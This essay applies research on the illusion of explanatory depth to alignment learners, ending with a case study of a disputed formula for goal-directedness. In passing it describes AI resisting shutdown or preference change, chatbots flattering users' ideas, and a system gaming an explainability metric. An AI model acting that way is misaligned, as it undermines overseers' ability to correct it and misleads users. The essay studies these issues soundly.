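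The reply holds up well for experienced researchers but poorly for beginners, who haven't yet learned to separate the word from its ordinary meaning. Even for researchers, keeping the meanings apart takes effort. One described tracking both the speaker's probable meaning and the strict one while listening to an argument, and being basically unable to do it when tired. That is one person's account of their own thinking, but it fits the weak link between memory and the illusion in Gaviria and Corredor's data.

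Replacing an everyday word with a technical phrase can also produce a false feeling of understanding. Turner suggested replacing "optimal" with a long phrase about the expected utility of actions given the beliefs one attributes to somebody. Another commenter worried that such a phrase gives the impression of knowing what one is talking about. It leaves open whether a utility function is the right way to describe an agent, what a belief is, and how anyone would tell whether a system has one. Similarly, a learner who defines agency as "whatever reinforcement learning produces" has a precise definition that probably isn't about agency.

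All of this rests on researchers' observations of themselves and one another. The closest thing to an experiment comes from physics teaching, where a word's everyday meaning also misleads students. German speakers use *Kraft*, the word for force, almost interchangeably with the words for power and energy, so many German-speaking students think of force as something a moving object contains and gradually uses up. In Newton's mechanics, a force acts on an object and accelerates it, and an object with no net force on it can keep moving forever.

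For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos of a little over two minutes, with the same drawings, the same speaker and nearly the same readability score. One video gave the Newtonian explanation, that a rolling golf ball stops because of friction. The other gave a misconception, that the ball stops when it has used up its stored force. The researchers assigned 149 first-year students, all training to be primary school teachers and most with little physics background, to watch one of the videos. The multiple-choice test included answers that fit Newton and answers that fit the misconception, and the researchers scored each kind separately from 0 to 1.

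| | Wrong video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct answers, before and after | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| Answers that fit the misconception, before and after | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.35 |

Both groups learned what their video taught and were equally sure that they had understood it, so their confidence gave no indication of which account was true. The researchers had expected the wrong video to make students even more confident than the correct one, since stored force matches everyday experience, but it did not. The measure of confidence also covered whether the video seemed correct and whether students felt they needed more teaching, and students may have trusted the video more because it came through their university. Still, feeling equally sure of a right idea and a wrong one is worse for a learner than feeling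 slightly surer of the wrong one.

A learner may hear that a trained AI "has a goal", meaning something it carries inside it and acts on until the goal is reached. Like the wrong account of the golf ball, this account of agency treats a pattern in how something moves or behaves as a substance stored inside it. It covers the familiar cases, and it might also be true of some systems. The students in Germany later got the correct explanation from lecturers who knew which video was wrong, whereas lecturers who teach about goals in AI disagree about which account is right.

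Details that explain nothing can also make an explanation more appealing. Zemla and Corral review several experiments on such details. Students remembered less of a lecture's explanation of how lightning forms when the lecturer added asides about how many Americans lightning kills each year. People rated their understanding of findings about the brain higher when they saw pictures of brain activity than when they saw the same information in a bar chart. People who had watched a short video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless" for learning to do so. A vivid story in which a robot knocks away the hand reaching for its off switch may similarly make learners feel they understand corrigibility, when they can picture the failure but have no better idea of how to prevent it.

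### Borrowed from experts, search engines and AI assistants

People's feeling of understanding depends partly on what they think others know. Experimenters have found that people rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they hear that scientists understand it, even if they learn nothing about how it works. People also tend to overestimate what they know about a subject when they think others in their community know it well. For most subjects, they are mistaking other people's knowledge for their own. A newcomer to an alignment reading group who hears everyone speak easily about agency may conclude that the concept is well understood and start speaking the same way, which can give the next newcomer the same impression.

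Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found the same confusion with the internet. In nine experiments, people who had searched online for explanations mistook access to information for their own understanding. Searching made them more confident that they could answer unrelated questions, and they expected their brains to be more active while answering than other participants did. The effect remained when the researchers equalised the time people spent and the material they read, so people weren't simply reporting that they had learned something.

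Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, again found that people who searched for an explanation rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanation without searching. Searching doesn't always have this effect. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation, covers nine more experiments, on explanations, translations and word puzzles, and concludes that the effect depends on the cues available during the search. According to the British Psychological Society, people who had used Google on one test also predicted higher scores on a second test, taken without help, than people who hadn't used it, but they did no better.

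An AI assistant gives the learner even less reason to notice where the knowledge came from. It answers the exact question in the learner's own terms, and it will rephrase the answer until the learner is satisfied. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that scientists who treat AI tools as knowledgeable colleagues risk overestimating how much they understand, and that scientists could collectively produce more while understanding less. They included the illusion of explanatory depth among the risks. They based their argument on earlier psychology research, including the work on search engines, and researchers have since run experiments with AI assistants.

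In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people, most of them students at European universities, ask a chatbot about an academic concept until they felt they understood it, for up to eight minutes. The participants rated their understanding out of 5 and then answered an open question, which a researcher marked out of 3. Those with an ordinary chatbot rated themselves at 4.65 and scored 1.90. For other groups, the researchers redesigned the chatbot to make students think harder. Participants who used one of these versions, called "future-self explanations", rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36.

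On the concept task, the differences in marks between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On a second task, a puzzle about finding a coin with a balance scale, people whose chatbot gave hints did reliably better than those with the ordinary one. In the concept task, people felt they understood a concept almost completely but then earned less than two thirds of the marks on it. Every group used some kind of chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged their understanding more accurately without one.

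*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) draws on two preregistered studies, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people using a language model scored about three points above the norm for the test but overestimated their own scores by about four points. These scores measure the person and the model together, so they don't show what the person understood afterwards. They are still relevant to another problem the paper raises, that a novice's work can now look like an expert's. A beginner's essay on agency used to show a mentor, and to some extent the beginner, where the beginner was confused. An essay written with a chatbot's help may read smoothly in those places.

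The best evidence on the other side comes from *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people that included a group without AI. Participants predicted how many of six problems they would solve on a final test. All the groups did better than they had predicted, by 0.93 of a problem without AI and 0.53 with an ordinary AI assistant. The AI users underestimated themselves by less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Confidence in an answer also predicted whether it was right about as well for AI users as for people without AI. Using AI evidently doesn't always make people overconfident, at least on problems with definite answers. People get some practice at judging whether they have solved a problem, but no similar practice at judging whether they have understood a concept like agency.

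How much the learner already knows seems to matter as well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had people judge whether an AI's solutions were correct, with different kinds of explanation attached. Those who knew how to solve the problem could check the answer themselves. Those who knew nothing did better with any explanation than with the bare solution. Others recognised the problem but weren't sure they could solve it. Of the kinds of explanation, a short summary of the AI's reasoning made this middle group most likely to accept a wrong answer, and a statement of the points for and against the answer helped them most. Someone a few months into conceptual alignment is usually in this group. They know the vocabulary and the standard examples, so a tidy paragraph on why some proposal makes an AI corrigible will look familiar enough for them to accept it.

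Formal education may not help much here. In *Can AI Help Explain AI* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show why an AI system had reached a decision. When an AI-written explanation came with the chart, they felt they understood it better and trusted it more. People with a master's degree or higher gained about as much in felt understanding as everyone else. Good explanations should have this effect, but bad ones can have it too, as the physics videos showed.

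The most serious cases involve people who come to believe they have solved a problem. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is addressed partly to readers who believe a chatbot has helped them finally solve a problem they had long thought about, with AI alignment as its example. A companion post by eggsyntax, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, describes the usual pattern. The person has a long conversation with a chatbot, or uses one that remembers earlier conversations. The idea often combines several fields in new terminology, the person hasn't published in the area, and the chatbot may have told them that their own doubts are a sign the idea is valid. The post gives no count of such people, and one commenter doubted that anyone capable of novel research would be taken in.

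The first check eggsyntax recommends is to give the idea to a different model with no memory of the person, without revealing whose idea it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight to put on the verdict. The second, which eggsyntax considers more important, is to state a hypothesis that could turn out false and test it with an experiment. Pure mathematics is exempt from the second check, though mathematicians can look for a proof. A learner with a new definition of agency often has neither an experiment to run nor a theorem to prove, and can use only the first, weaker check.

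One reader recognised their current project in the list of warning signs and felt crushed, but then half decided that the list did not apply because the chatbot had only helped to organise the reasoning, not supplied it. They kept working, with growing dread. Experts did not answer their messages, and the reader did not want to post the idea publicly in case it was good. They eventually decided to write it up for peer review, because then somebody would have to assess it.

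## Whether the finding extends to unsolved conceptual problems

Psychologists found the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people about things like zippers and toilets. Applying it to people who are trying to understand agency takes an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People overrate how well they can explain how things work.
2. They do so for abstract subjects as well as devices, and even after training in the subject.
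3. A learner's ideas about agency and corrigibility are the kind of knowledge that people overrate.
4. Overrating them costs the learner something.

If this is true, learners of conceptual alignment probably think they understand its central concepts better than they do, and have good reason to check. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring the illusion in alignment learners, so for now the conclusion depends entirely on the argument.

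The claim that people overrate their explanatory knowledge holds up well for devices and natural processes, though some of the drop in ratings reflects a general loss of confidence. Explaining something once doesn't remove the illusion. In Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, participants attended two sessions a week apart. In the second, they still overrated their understanding to some extent, both of devices they had already explained and of new ones. Explaining also lowered their ratings by more than it had in the first session. A learner who discovers gaps in their understanding during one session with a mentor will probably overrate it again later.

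### Abstract subjects and trained people

Government policies are closer to alignment concepts than zippers are, because a policy can't be physically taken apart. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, merit pay for teachers and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After participants explained step by step how two of the policies worked, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7, similar to the drops other researchers have found for devices.

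The researchers mainly wanted to know how this affected political opinions. They measured how far each person's position was from neutral, from 0 for no preference to 3 for the strongest support or opposition. Among people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have softened their answers out of embarrassment at a poor explanation, so another group stated their positions only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19.

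In a second experiment, some participants listed reasons for their position on a policy instead of explaining how it worked. Their positions did not change, and their ratings of their own understanding fell only slightly, mostly because some people could not think of any reason. In a third, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the issue. Those with strong opinions were less likely to give it after trying to explain the policy than after listing reasons.

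The effect on opinions has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again said they understood a policy less well after trying to explain it, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, surveyed 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, ran an experiment with 296 people and found no support for the idea that exposing the illusion weakens prejudice against groups whose views differ from one's own.

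FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the 2013 work as having failed to replicate twice. That is fair for political moderation, but it could mislead readers interested in understanding, since Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce the fall in ratings of understanding. The argument about alignment depends only on that fall. The failure to replicate moderation still matters to a mentor, because it suggests that a learner can admit to not understanding corrigibility and still believe just as firmly that it is impossible to achieve.

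People may also judge their understanding partly by what they think they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor found earlier that the illusion was larger for social and historical topics that people thought were more desirable to understand, even after controlling for familiarity. This effect could be strong in a fellowship where everyone is expected to understand corrigibility. But when Gaviria and Corredor tested for it again in their 2024 experiment on Colombian history, they did not find it.

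Training only partly protects people from the illusion. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of things, and that they were then surprised by how limited their explanations were. According to Fisher and Keil, graduates are overconfident about their degree subjects because they do not realise how much detail they have forgotten.

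This fits a graduate ten years out of university better than a fellow who has been reading about agency for ten weeks and has had less time to forget. But forgetting can be quick. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that within weeks or years a scientist may remember little of a study except its conclusion, and that the scientist's notes may preserve the feeling of understanding better than the understanding itself. A learner who rereads notes on corrigibility and finds them all familiar could easily mistake that familiarity for understanding.

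Researchers on unsolved problems are more like scientists than like people who once studied thermodynamics, and the case that scientists have the illusion rests mainly on argument. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that scientists think with the same minds as everybody else. Journals give them detailed instructions for presenting data and methods, but none for presenting explanations. They also depend on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they cannot test. Most relevant here, participants in the experiments could compare their answers with a correct expert explanation, but a scientist at the edge of a field has none to consult. Ylikoski calls these suggestions somewhat speculative and allows that some of the causes may make scientists underestimate their understanding.

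*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds cases from history. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton was asked which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer but gave a faulty explanation, which would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. This is a warning to anyone who hopes that mathematics will settle whether they have understood a concept. However, one famous case doesn't show how often scientists make such mistakes, and the essay isn't fully independent of the original experiments, because one of its three authors, Frank Keil, helped run them. Keil had already suggested in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that scientists' understanding may be about as patchy as laypeople's, adding that science somehow works anyway.

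So the illusion extends to at least some abstract subjects, and to educated people in their own fields. But some people know how a cap-and-trade system works, and the laws of thermodynamics are in textbooks. Nobody yet has a comparable explanation of agency or corrigibility, and that difference matters more than whether a subject is abstract.

### Three ways to lack an explanation

A person may be unable to explain something because they haven't learned the existing explanation, because nobody has one, or because the question is muddled. People in the experiments who couldn't explain a zipper were in the first situation. People learning about alignment can be in any of the three, sometimes within a single conversation.

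Some of what alignment learners study is much like the zipper. *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) explains why researchers expect an AI to resist having its preferences changed. Suppose an AI wants to cure a disease, and its makers plan to make it want to play chess instead. The AI can foresee that it would then do less to cure the disease, which is a bad outcome by its current preferences, so it has a reason to prevent the change. A learner who claims to understand this argument but can't say why the AI would judge the change by its present preferences rather than its future ones is making the same mistake as someone who overrates their knowledge of zippers. The experiments apply here about as well as they apply to any new topic.

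They apply less well to how to make an AI corrigible. According to the same essay, people thought that even specifying corrigibility, let alone building it, would take more theoretical progress. Psychologists could not run the full procedure on such a topic, because nobody could write the expert explanation that participants read at the end. The rating scale would also lose its meaning, because Rozenblit and Keil taught people what a 7 was by showing them a thorough explanation of a crossbow, and nobody can write the equivalent for corrigibility. A learner who gives themselves a 4 might mean that they are halfway to a full understanding, or that they know as much as anyone does.

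People can still overrate their understanding of an unsolved problem. Ylikoski treats understanding as the ability to work out correctly what would happen if things were different. Someone who understands a proposal for corrigibility should therefore be able to say what an AI built that way would do if its operator gave a confusing order, or if two operators disagreed. If they think they understand it but can't say, they have overrated their understanding, even if everyone else would do just as badly. Other people can often check the answer, because it follows from the proposal. For example, a reader can see that a definition would let the AI lie to its operator without knowing how to build a corrigible AI.

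Whether people tend to overrate themselves in this situation is harder to say. One way to judge is to see whether the things that cause the illusion for devices are also present. Ylikoski describes four causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested:

- People can see how some parts of a device fit together when it is in front of them, and mistake what they can see for what they know. Corrigibility offers nothing to look at, so this cause is mostly absent.
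- Understanding what a part does brings a rush of insight, which people mistake for understanding the smaller parts inside it. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that they know how brake pads work. Functional explanations of corrigibility invite the same mistake.
- It is hard to know in advance what a finished explanation will look like, so people can't easily test themselves. For an unsolved problem this is much worse.
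- People seldom explain things, so they have little experience of failing to. This depends on the learner. Someone who meets a mentor every week explains things often, while someone who only reads does not.

On balance, this favours the view that the illusion extends to unsolved problems. But the listed causes are conjectures about why people overestimate their understanding of objects like zippers, and nobody knows how much each one contributes.

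People can feel they understand something that has no explanation. Wilson reports that when Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people that scientists understood a phenomenon, people rated their own understanding of it higher, even though the phenomenon was made up. The feeling could not have come from a half-remembered explanation, because none existed.

The same result gives some reason for optimism. Those participants had been misled about what scientists knew, whereas a good mentor tells newcomers that corrigibility is an open problem. If hearing that experts understand something raises people's ratings of their own understanding, hearing that experts don't may keep those ratings low. This works only if newcomers believe the mentor. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* lists as a separate illusion the belief that the best experts fully understand something one doesn't understand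 oneself, and newcomers may well believe this about researchers they admire.

The experiments are least informative when the question itself is muddled. The closest evidence comes from *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, which found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts the experimenters had invented, regardless of how much they actually knew. People who thought they knew a lot about biology were also more likely to make this kind of false claim about biology. A learner who feels familiar with alignment might similarly claim to understand an AI's "true goal" in a case where the phrase doesn't refer to anything. This is only an analogy, because a muddled idea, unlike an invented one, usually has something sensible in it.

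Statisticians, for example, have disagreed over a question that may be ambiguous. In 1967, the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a school that weighs its students at the start and end of the year. Individual students gain or lose weight, but the boys' average stays the same, as does the girls' lower average. One statistician concludes that the school's diet has had no effect on either group. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and finds that the boys gained more.

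Both statisticians calculated correctly. If a boy and a girl both weigh 60 kilos in September, the girl may be heavy for a girl and the boy light for a boy. Regression to the mean then predicts that she will probably lose a little weight and he will probably gain a little. Lord thought the second statistician's conclusion was absurd and said so in another short paper two years later. Respected statisticians have defended it ever since, some by arguing that the causal question is ambiguous. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* sides with Lord. This is troubling for a learner because either statistician could have given a fluent, step-by-step explanation and felt no gap in it.

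The same thing can happen with the question of whether a chess program is "really" an agent. The answer is easily yes on one meaning of "agent" and easily no on another, so a learner can give either answer without getting stuck. Wilson and Marsh found that people lowered their ratings when they noticed something missing from an explanation. A muddled question may therefore leave a learner's confidence intact when it should fall.

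What a learner should do after failing to explain something also depends on why they failed. If other people have the explanation, the learner should read it. If nobody has it, more reading won't help much, and it is more useful to find the exact step where everyone's explanation stops. If the question is muddled, the learner needs to replace it with a clearer one, because looking for an answer to the original may waste months. All three failures probably feel much the same to the learner, which is one reason to ask somebody who knows the field.

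Researchers could test much of this fairly cheaply. They could ask fellows on a training programme to rate their understanding of topics before and after explaining them, including some with settled explanations, such as how a chess program chooses a move, and some without. A comparison group would copy out a text instead of explaining the topics. If ratings fell as much for the open topics as for the settled ones, the argument would no longer rely on analogy.

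### The click of insight

Learners notice a moment when an idea falls into place, as Shimi did when an argument "just clicked", and treat that moment as evidence that the idea is right. They don't usually rate their understanding out of 7.

Experiments have shown that people can attach the feeling of insight to the wrong thing. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues showed 300 people statements, some of which contained a scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (Indiana Public Media, 2023). Participants had to unscramble the word before rating how true the statement was. They gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagrams they had solved, even when the statements were false. Solving an anagram gives no information about metals, so they seem to have mistaken the pleasure of solving it for a sign that the statement was true.

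The same group later tried claims that are much harder to check, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* reports that 3,000 people rated such claims as truer when they solved an anagram and had an aha moment at the same time. In a further experiment with 1,564 people, the effect appeared only when the claim and the insight came together, so it was not simply that solving puzzles put people in an agreeable mood.

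This is closer to alignment than the lithium example is, since nobody can look up whether a definition of agency is right. A learner may work through a neat derivation, feel a flash of insight when the last line follows, and become more convinced that the definition captures what agency is, though the derivation doesn't show that. Ylikoski describes a similar confusion among scientists. Learning the mathematics of a theory takes so much work that a scientist may mistake understanding the theory for understanding the thing it is about, although people can understand false theories. But the anagrams were unrelated to the claims, whereas a learner's insight is normally about the idea in question. The experiments show that the feeling can mislead, but not how often it misleads people who are thinking hard about one problem.

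There is good evidence that the aha feeling is often right. Warren (2022) reports in *Aha! moments give a “ring of truth” to completely unrelated statements* that people are more likely to have an aha moment when they have found the correct solution to a problem than an incorrect one. Laukkonen and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people rely on the feeling because it helps them make quick decisions.

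How far a click can be trusted also depends on how often a person's ideas are right to begin with. Suppose that people feel a click with 80% of their right ideas and 30% of their wrong ones (the numbers are invented). If half of their ideas about a set of puzzles are right, then out of 100 ideas, 40 right ones and 15 wrong ones will click, so 73% of the ideas that click are right. On an unsolved problem, perhaps only 10 ideas in 100 are right. Then 8 right ideas and 27 wrong ones will click, so only 23% of the ideas that click are right, even though the feeling distinguishes right ideas from wrong ones as well as before.

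The true figures could be better or worse. Still, someone whose insights about programming have nearly always been right has good reason to trust their insights in that field, but should be slower to act on the same feeling of insight about corrigibility.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people treat the feeling of clarity as a sign that they have looked into something enough and can stop. Nguyen's main concern is that others can exploit this. A conspiracy theory can seem to fit together better than an honest investigator's account because its makers don't have to get the facts right. Even without a manipulator, an alignment learner can be misled in this way, since a tidy but mistaken definition has the same advantage over an accurate but messy one. Ylikoski, drawing on Keil, also treats the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop, and considers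 it useful on the whole because nobody has time to understand everything completely.

### What overrating costs

The most obvious harm of the illusion is that people stop too early. It may also make them harder to teach. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* argues that people under the illusion are unlikely to believe that experts know something they don't. PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* reports that in the paper's five studies, making people feel ignorant increased the weight they gave to expert opinion relative to public opinion.

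Becoming more receptive is probably an improvement for a learner in economics, but in alignment it depends on what the learner becomes receptive to. It helps to take a mentor's criticism of a weak step more seriously, but a learner who replaces their own theory of agency with the mentor's may have exchanged one unproven idea for another, and may feel surer of the new one because an expert believes it.

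Overrating one's understanding also has benefits. Ylikoski observes that scientists are usually deciding which theory to work on, not which to accept as true, and someone who saw every gap in an idea from the start might never work on it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that inventors got aeroplanes to fly while knowing little more than that air passing over the wings somehow kept them up, and that scientists who misunderstand something sometimes design the wrong experiment and discover something new.

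Those benefits depend on something outside the theory to correct it. An aeroplane built on a poor theory of lift will either fly or not, but a definition of corrigibility can seem right for months, while its author builds further work on it, until somebody asks what it implies in a particular case. Alignment researchers have published accounts of this happening, including one about a definition of goal-directedness and another about a formula for corrigibility.

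## A definition of goal-directedness that seemed complete

Early in 2021, Shimi posted "A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness", a set of formulas for judging from a system's behaviour how far it aims at a goal. Shimi expected "artillery fire" from critics, and thought the definition would give the idea of goal-directedness a firmer basis if it survived. A rewritten version, "Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness", soon replaced the post. Most of the formulas stayed the same, but instead of a definition, Shimi now called them statistics that reduce everything a system does to what a person needs to study its goals.

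### What the formulas measured

Shimi started by assuming unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what a system would do in every environment. Nobody can know that much about a real system, but the assumption separates what goal-directedness is from how to detect it. Looking inside the system would come later, as a practical way to predict its behavior.

In this scheme, a goal is a rule that picks out, for each environment, the states the system should reach. For a robot vacuum cleaner placed in different flats, one candidate goal is to be on the charging dock. The rule "be wherever this robot ends up" would fit any robot perfectly but explain nothing. Applying that rule requires running the robot's own program, so the rule takes more code to state than the robot does. Shimi therefore allowed only goals that take less code to state than the system itself.

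Shimi then attached four numbers to each goal:

- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that states the goal. It helps in choosing between goals that do about equally well on the other three, by suggesting which one training is more likely to produce.
- Generalization is how often the system reaches the goal across all environments and starting points, minus a correction for goals that random wandering would soon reach. A robot that docks in nine flats out of ten does well, unless the dock covers most of the floor.
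- Efficiency compares the system's route with the shortest one. A robot that takes 40 steps when 20 would do gets 0.5.
- Explainability is how closely the system's choices match the preferences of a program trained to reach the goal.

Explainability comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in treating something as having beliefs and goals when this helps them predict what it will do. The trained program didn't have to be perfect, since AlphaGo was still trying to win even though it lost to its successor AlphaZero. Shimi included a separate number for how well a simple mechanical rule predicts the system. If "turn left at every wall" predicts the robot's path as well as "head for the dock" does, there is little reason to say that the robot wants to reach the dock.

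Shimi acknowledged not knowing how easily a random walker must reach a goal before the goal counts as trivial, or how much better than random the trained program must be. Even so, Shimi concluded, "I believe this is progress", because the statistics gave people common ground for arguing about goals.

### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments, first to the phrase "sufficient statistics". In statistics, a summary is sufficient if it keeps all the information relevant to some question. If you toss a coin a hundred times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. So if Shimi's numbers are sufficient, nothing else about a system can affect how goal-directed it is. This is much harder to show than that the numbers are relevant, and Wentworth pointed out that the post contained no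 attempt to argue for it.

Shimi called this "spot-on pushback" and admitted having no argument that the numbers were literally sufficient. But Shimi still thought making the claim was productive, because it gave people something concrete to investigate. They could take any question about goals, check whether the numbers were enough to answer it, and if not, look for what was missing.

Wentworth replied that Shimi was still missing something important, and used the explainability formula as an example. The trained program gives each available action a value, which is roughly how well it expects to do after taking that action. The formula compares the best action at each step with the one the system took:

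deviation = average over steps of (value of best action − value of action taken) ÷ value of best action

If the best action is worth 10 and the system takes one worth 8, the deviation for that step is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the preferences unchanged, because the best action is still better by 2. But the formula now gives 2 ÷ 100, or 0.02. The goal and the behaviour are the same, yet the goal seems to explain the behaviour ten times better.

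Wentworth also asked why Shimi hadn't taken the logarithm of the values first, or added 3 to the denominator. Such changes may sound like quibbles, but they can affect which of two goals explains a system better. Suppose that for goal A the best action is worth 10 and the action taken is worth 8, while for goal B they are worth 100 and 82 (the numbers are invented):

| Formula | Deviation from A | Deviation from B | Better explanation |
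|---|---|---|---|
| Shimi's | 0.20 | 0.18 | B |
| 3 added to the denominator | 0.15 | 0.17 | A |
| Logarithms of the values | 0.10 | 0.04 | B |
| 90 added to every value | 0.02 | 0.09 | A |

Shimi's post gave no reason to prefer one row to another.

Shimi's training reward causes a further problem, which Wentworth didn't mention. The program gets −1 for each state that isn't a goal and 0 for reaching one, so no action can have a positive value. If the best action is worth −3 and the system takes one worth −5, the formula gives 2 ÷ −3, or about −0.67. Taking the best action gives 0, so the worse action would count as a smaller deviation. Adding a constant could make every value positive, but the result would then depend on the size of the constant.

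Wentworth told Shimi not to focus too much on the constant, because the broader problem was using arbitrary formulas for intuitive ideas. If several formulas that aren't mathematically equivalent seem equally plausible as measures of an idea, at least one is wrong, and people don't yet understand the idea well enough to measure it. Unless there is a reason for every choice in a formula, it is only a proxy, like judging an AI's actions by how often a human presses an approval button. A proxy may be fine for framing a question, but it fails when something optimises for it. For example, a system trained to score well on explainability might do so by adding a huge constant to the values.

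The two then talked in private, and Shimi came to agree. Shimi compared the arguments for a formula to a set of equations. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, so presenting 7 and 3 as the answer would be misleading. Adding x − y = 4 leaves only that pair. Shimi's arguments for generalization, efficiency and explainability had allowed many formulas, so Shimi spent the next few days looking for arguments that would allow only one.

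### Correlation and secret messages

Wentworth expanded the objection into a post, *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, which tells a fictional story about real scientists. In the early twentieth century, the statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of the correlation coefficient as a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another. The measure has sensible properties. It is 0 when there is no information, 1 when one quantity reveals the other completely, and the same in both directions. Engineers at Bell Telephone then design a military communication system in which the signal the enemy can see has zero correlation with the secret message, but the enemy still reads the messages.

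For example, suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1, with equal chances, and the visible signal is its square. Their correlation is zero, because −1 and 1 cancel out. But a signal of 0 reveals the secret, and a signal of 1 rules out 0.

In the story, Claude Shannon solves the problem with mutual information, the average number of bits saved when sending one quantity to someone who already knows the other. In the small example, the signal carries about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. Other formulas, including ones that transform both quantities before correlating them, also have Pearson's sensible properties. But Shannon's argument about bits leads to a single formula, so Wentworth trusts it in situations Shannon hadn't considered.

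Some readers thought the contrast was less clear-cut than the post suggested. One pointed out that a scrambled message can share a lot of mutual information with the original even though no realistic computer could recover it, so for someone designing codes, Shannon's formula overstates what an enemy can learn. Another asked whether variance, the usual measure of how spread out numbers are, was just as arbitrary, since you could average the plain distances from the mean instead of their squares. Others replied that variance is special because it determines how spread out the sum of many independent quantities will be.

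The example of variance suggests that Wentworth's test is slightly too strict. Someone can find two formulas for spread plausible without being confused about spread, because each may suit a different purpose. But someone who picks one without giving a purpose has left something undecided. This fits Shimi's later view that one clarifies an idea with an application in mind. *Math That Clicks* offers related advice, that the concept should "jump out of the math". A reader who sees only Shimi's formula might find it hard to guess that it measures how well a goal explains behaviour.

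### An illusion or an ordinary mistake

Nobody asked Shimi to rate their understanding of goal-directedness before and after the exchange, so the exchange can't count as a measured case of the illusion of explanatory depth. Shimi was more careful than someone who wrongly claims to know how a zipper works. Three of the four numbers came from intuitions that Shimi found in a literature review written with Joe Collman and Michele Campolo. Shimi admitted in the post that some parameters were arbitrary and repeatedly asked readers to record their own predictions. Researchers often propose formulas that turn out to be wrong, and this could be seen as a normal example.

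The case is unusual because Shimi had already explained the idea step by step, in far more detail than people in the experiments give for a zipper, without discovering the problem. The explainability formula gave nearly complete instructions for calculating a number. Students in Wilson and Marsh's experiment became less confident when they noticed a gap, but a formula can look finished without any reason for choosing it over others. Writing it down may even have made that gap harder to see.

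False clarity is therefore a better name for what happened. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi described the relief of returning to formal work, and how easy it then is to study a definition and forget to check whether it fits the idea it was meant to capture. Shimi also admitted that an earlier post was wrong to argue that one could clarify goal-directedness without looking much at applications. Applications might have supplied the missing reasons, and Wentworth recommends working from several of them. This is one person's account of their own motives, written after a public correction, so it might make the cause seem clearer than it was.

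Shimi warned about a second trap, judging a definition by the standards of mathematics. A researcher who misses the elegance of theorems may choose a neat definition that leaves out a crucial detail over a messy one that includes it. Shimi thought that most work of this kind needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions, and that newcomers wrongly believe they must master much harder mathematics. But Shimi advised people trained in philosophy or social science, who may already distrust formulas, to build more mathematical models.

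Shimi's defence of publishing the post is still partly convincing. If the post had only remarked that goal-directed systems tend to reach their goals in many environments, Wentworth would have had nothing to add 90 to. In the comments on the first version, one reader preferred to call every AI agent goal-directed, since people build such agents to pursue goals, and asked how Shimi's numbers related to safety. Neither side gave way in that discussion, while the dispute over the formula ended in agreement. This is only one thread, but it suggests that a learner with a shaky idea has good reason to write it as a formula and show it to someone willing to attack it, since a formula that nobody reads closely could mislead its author for years.

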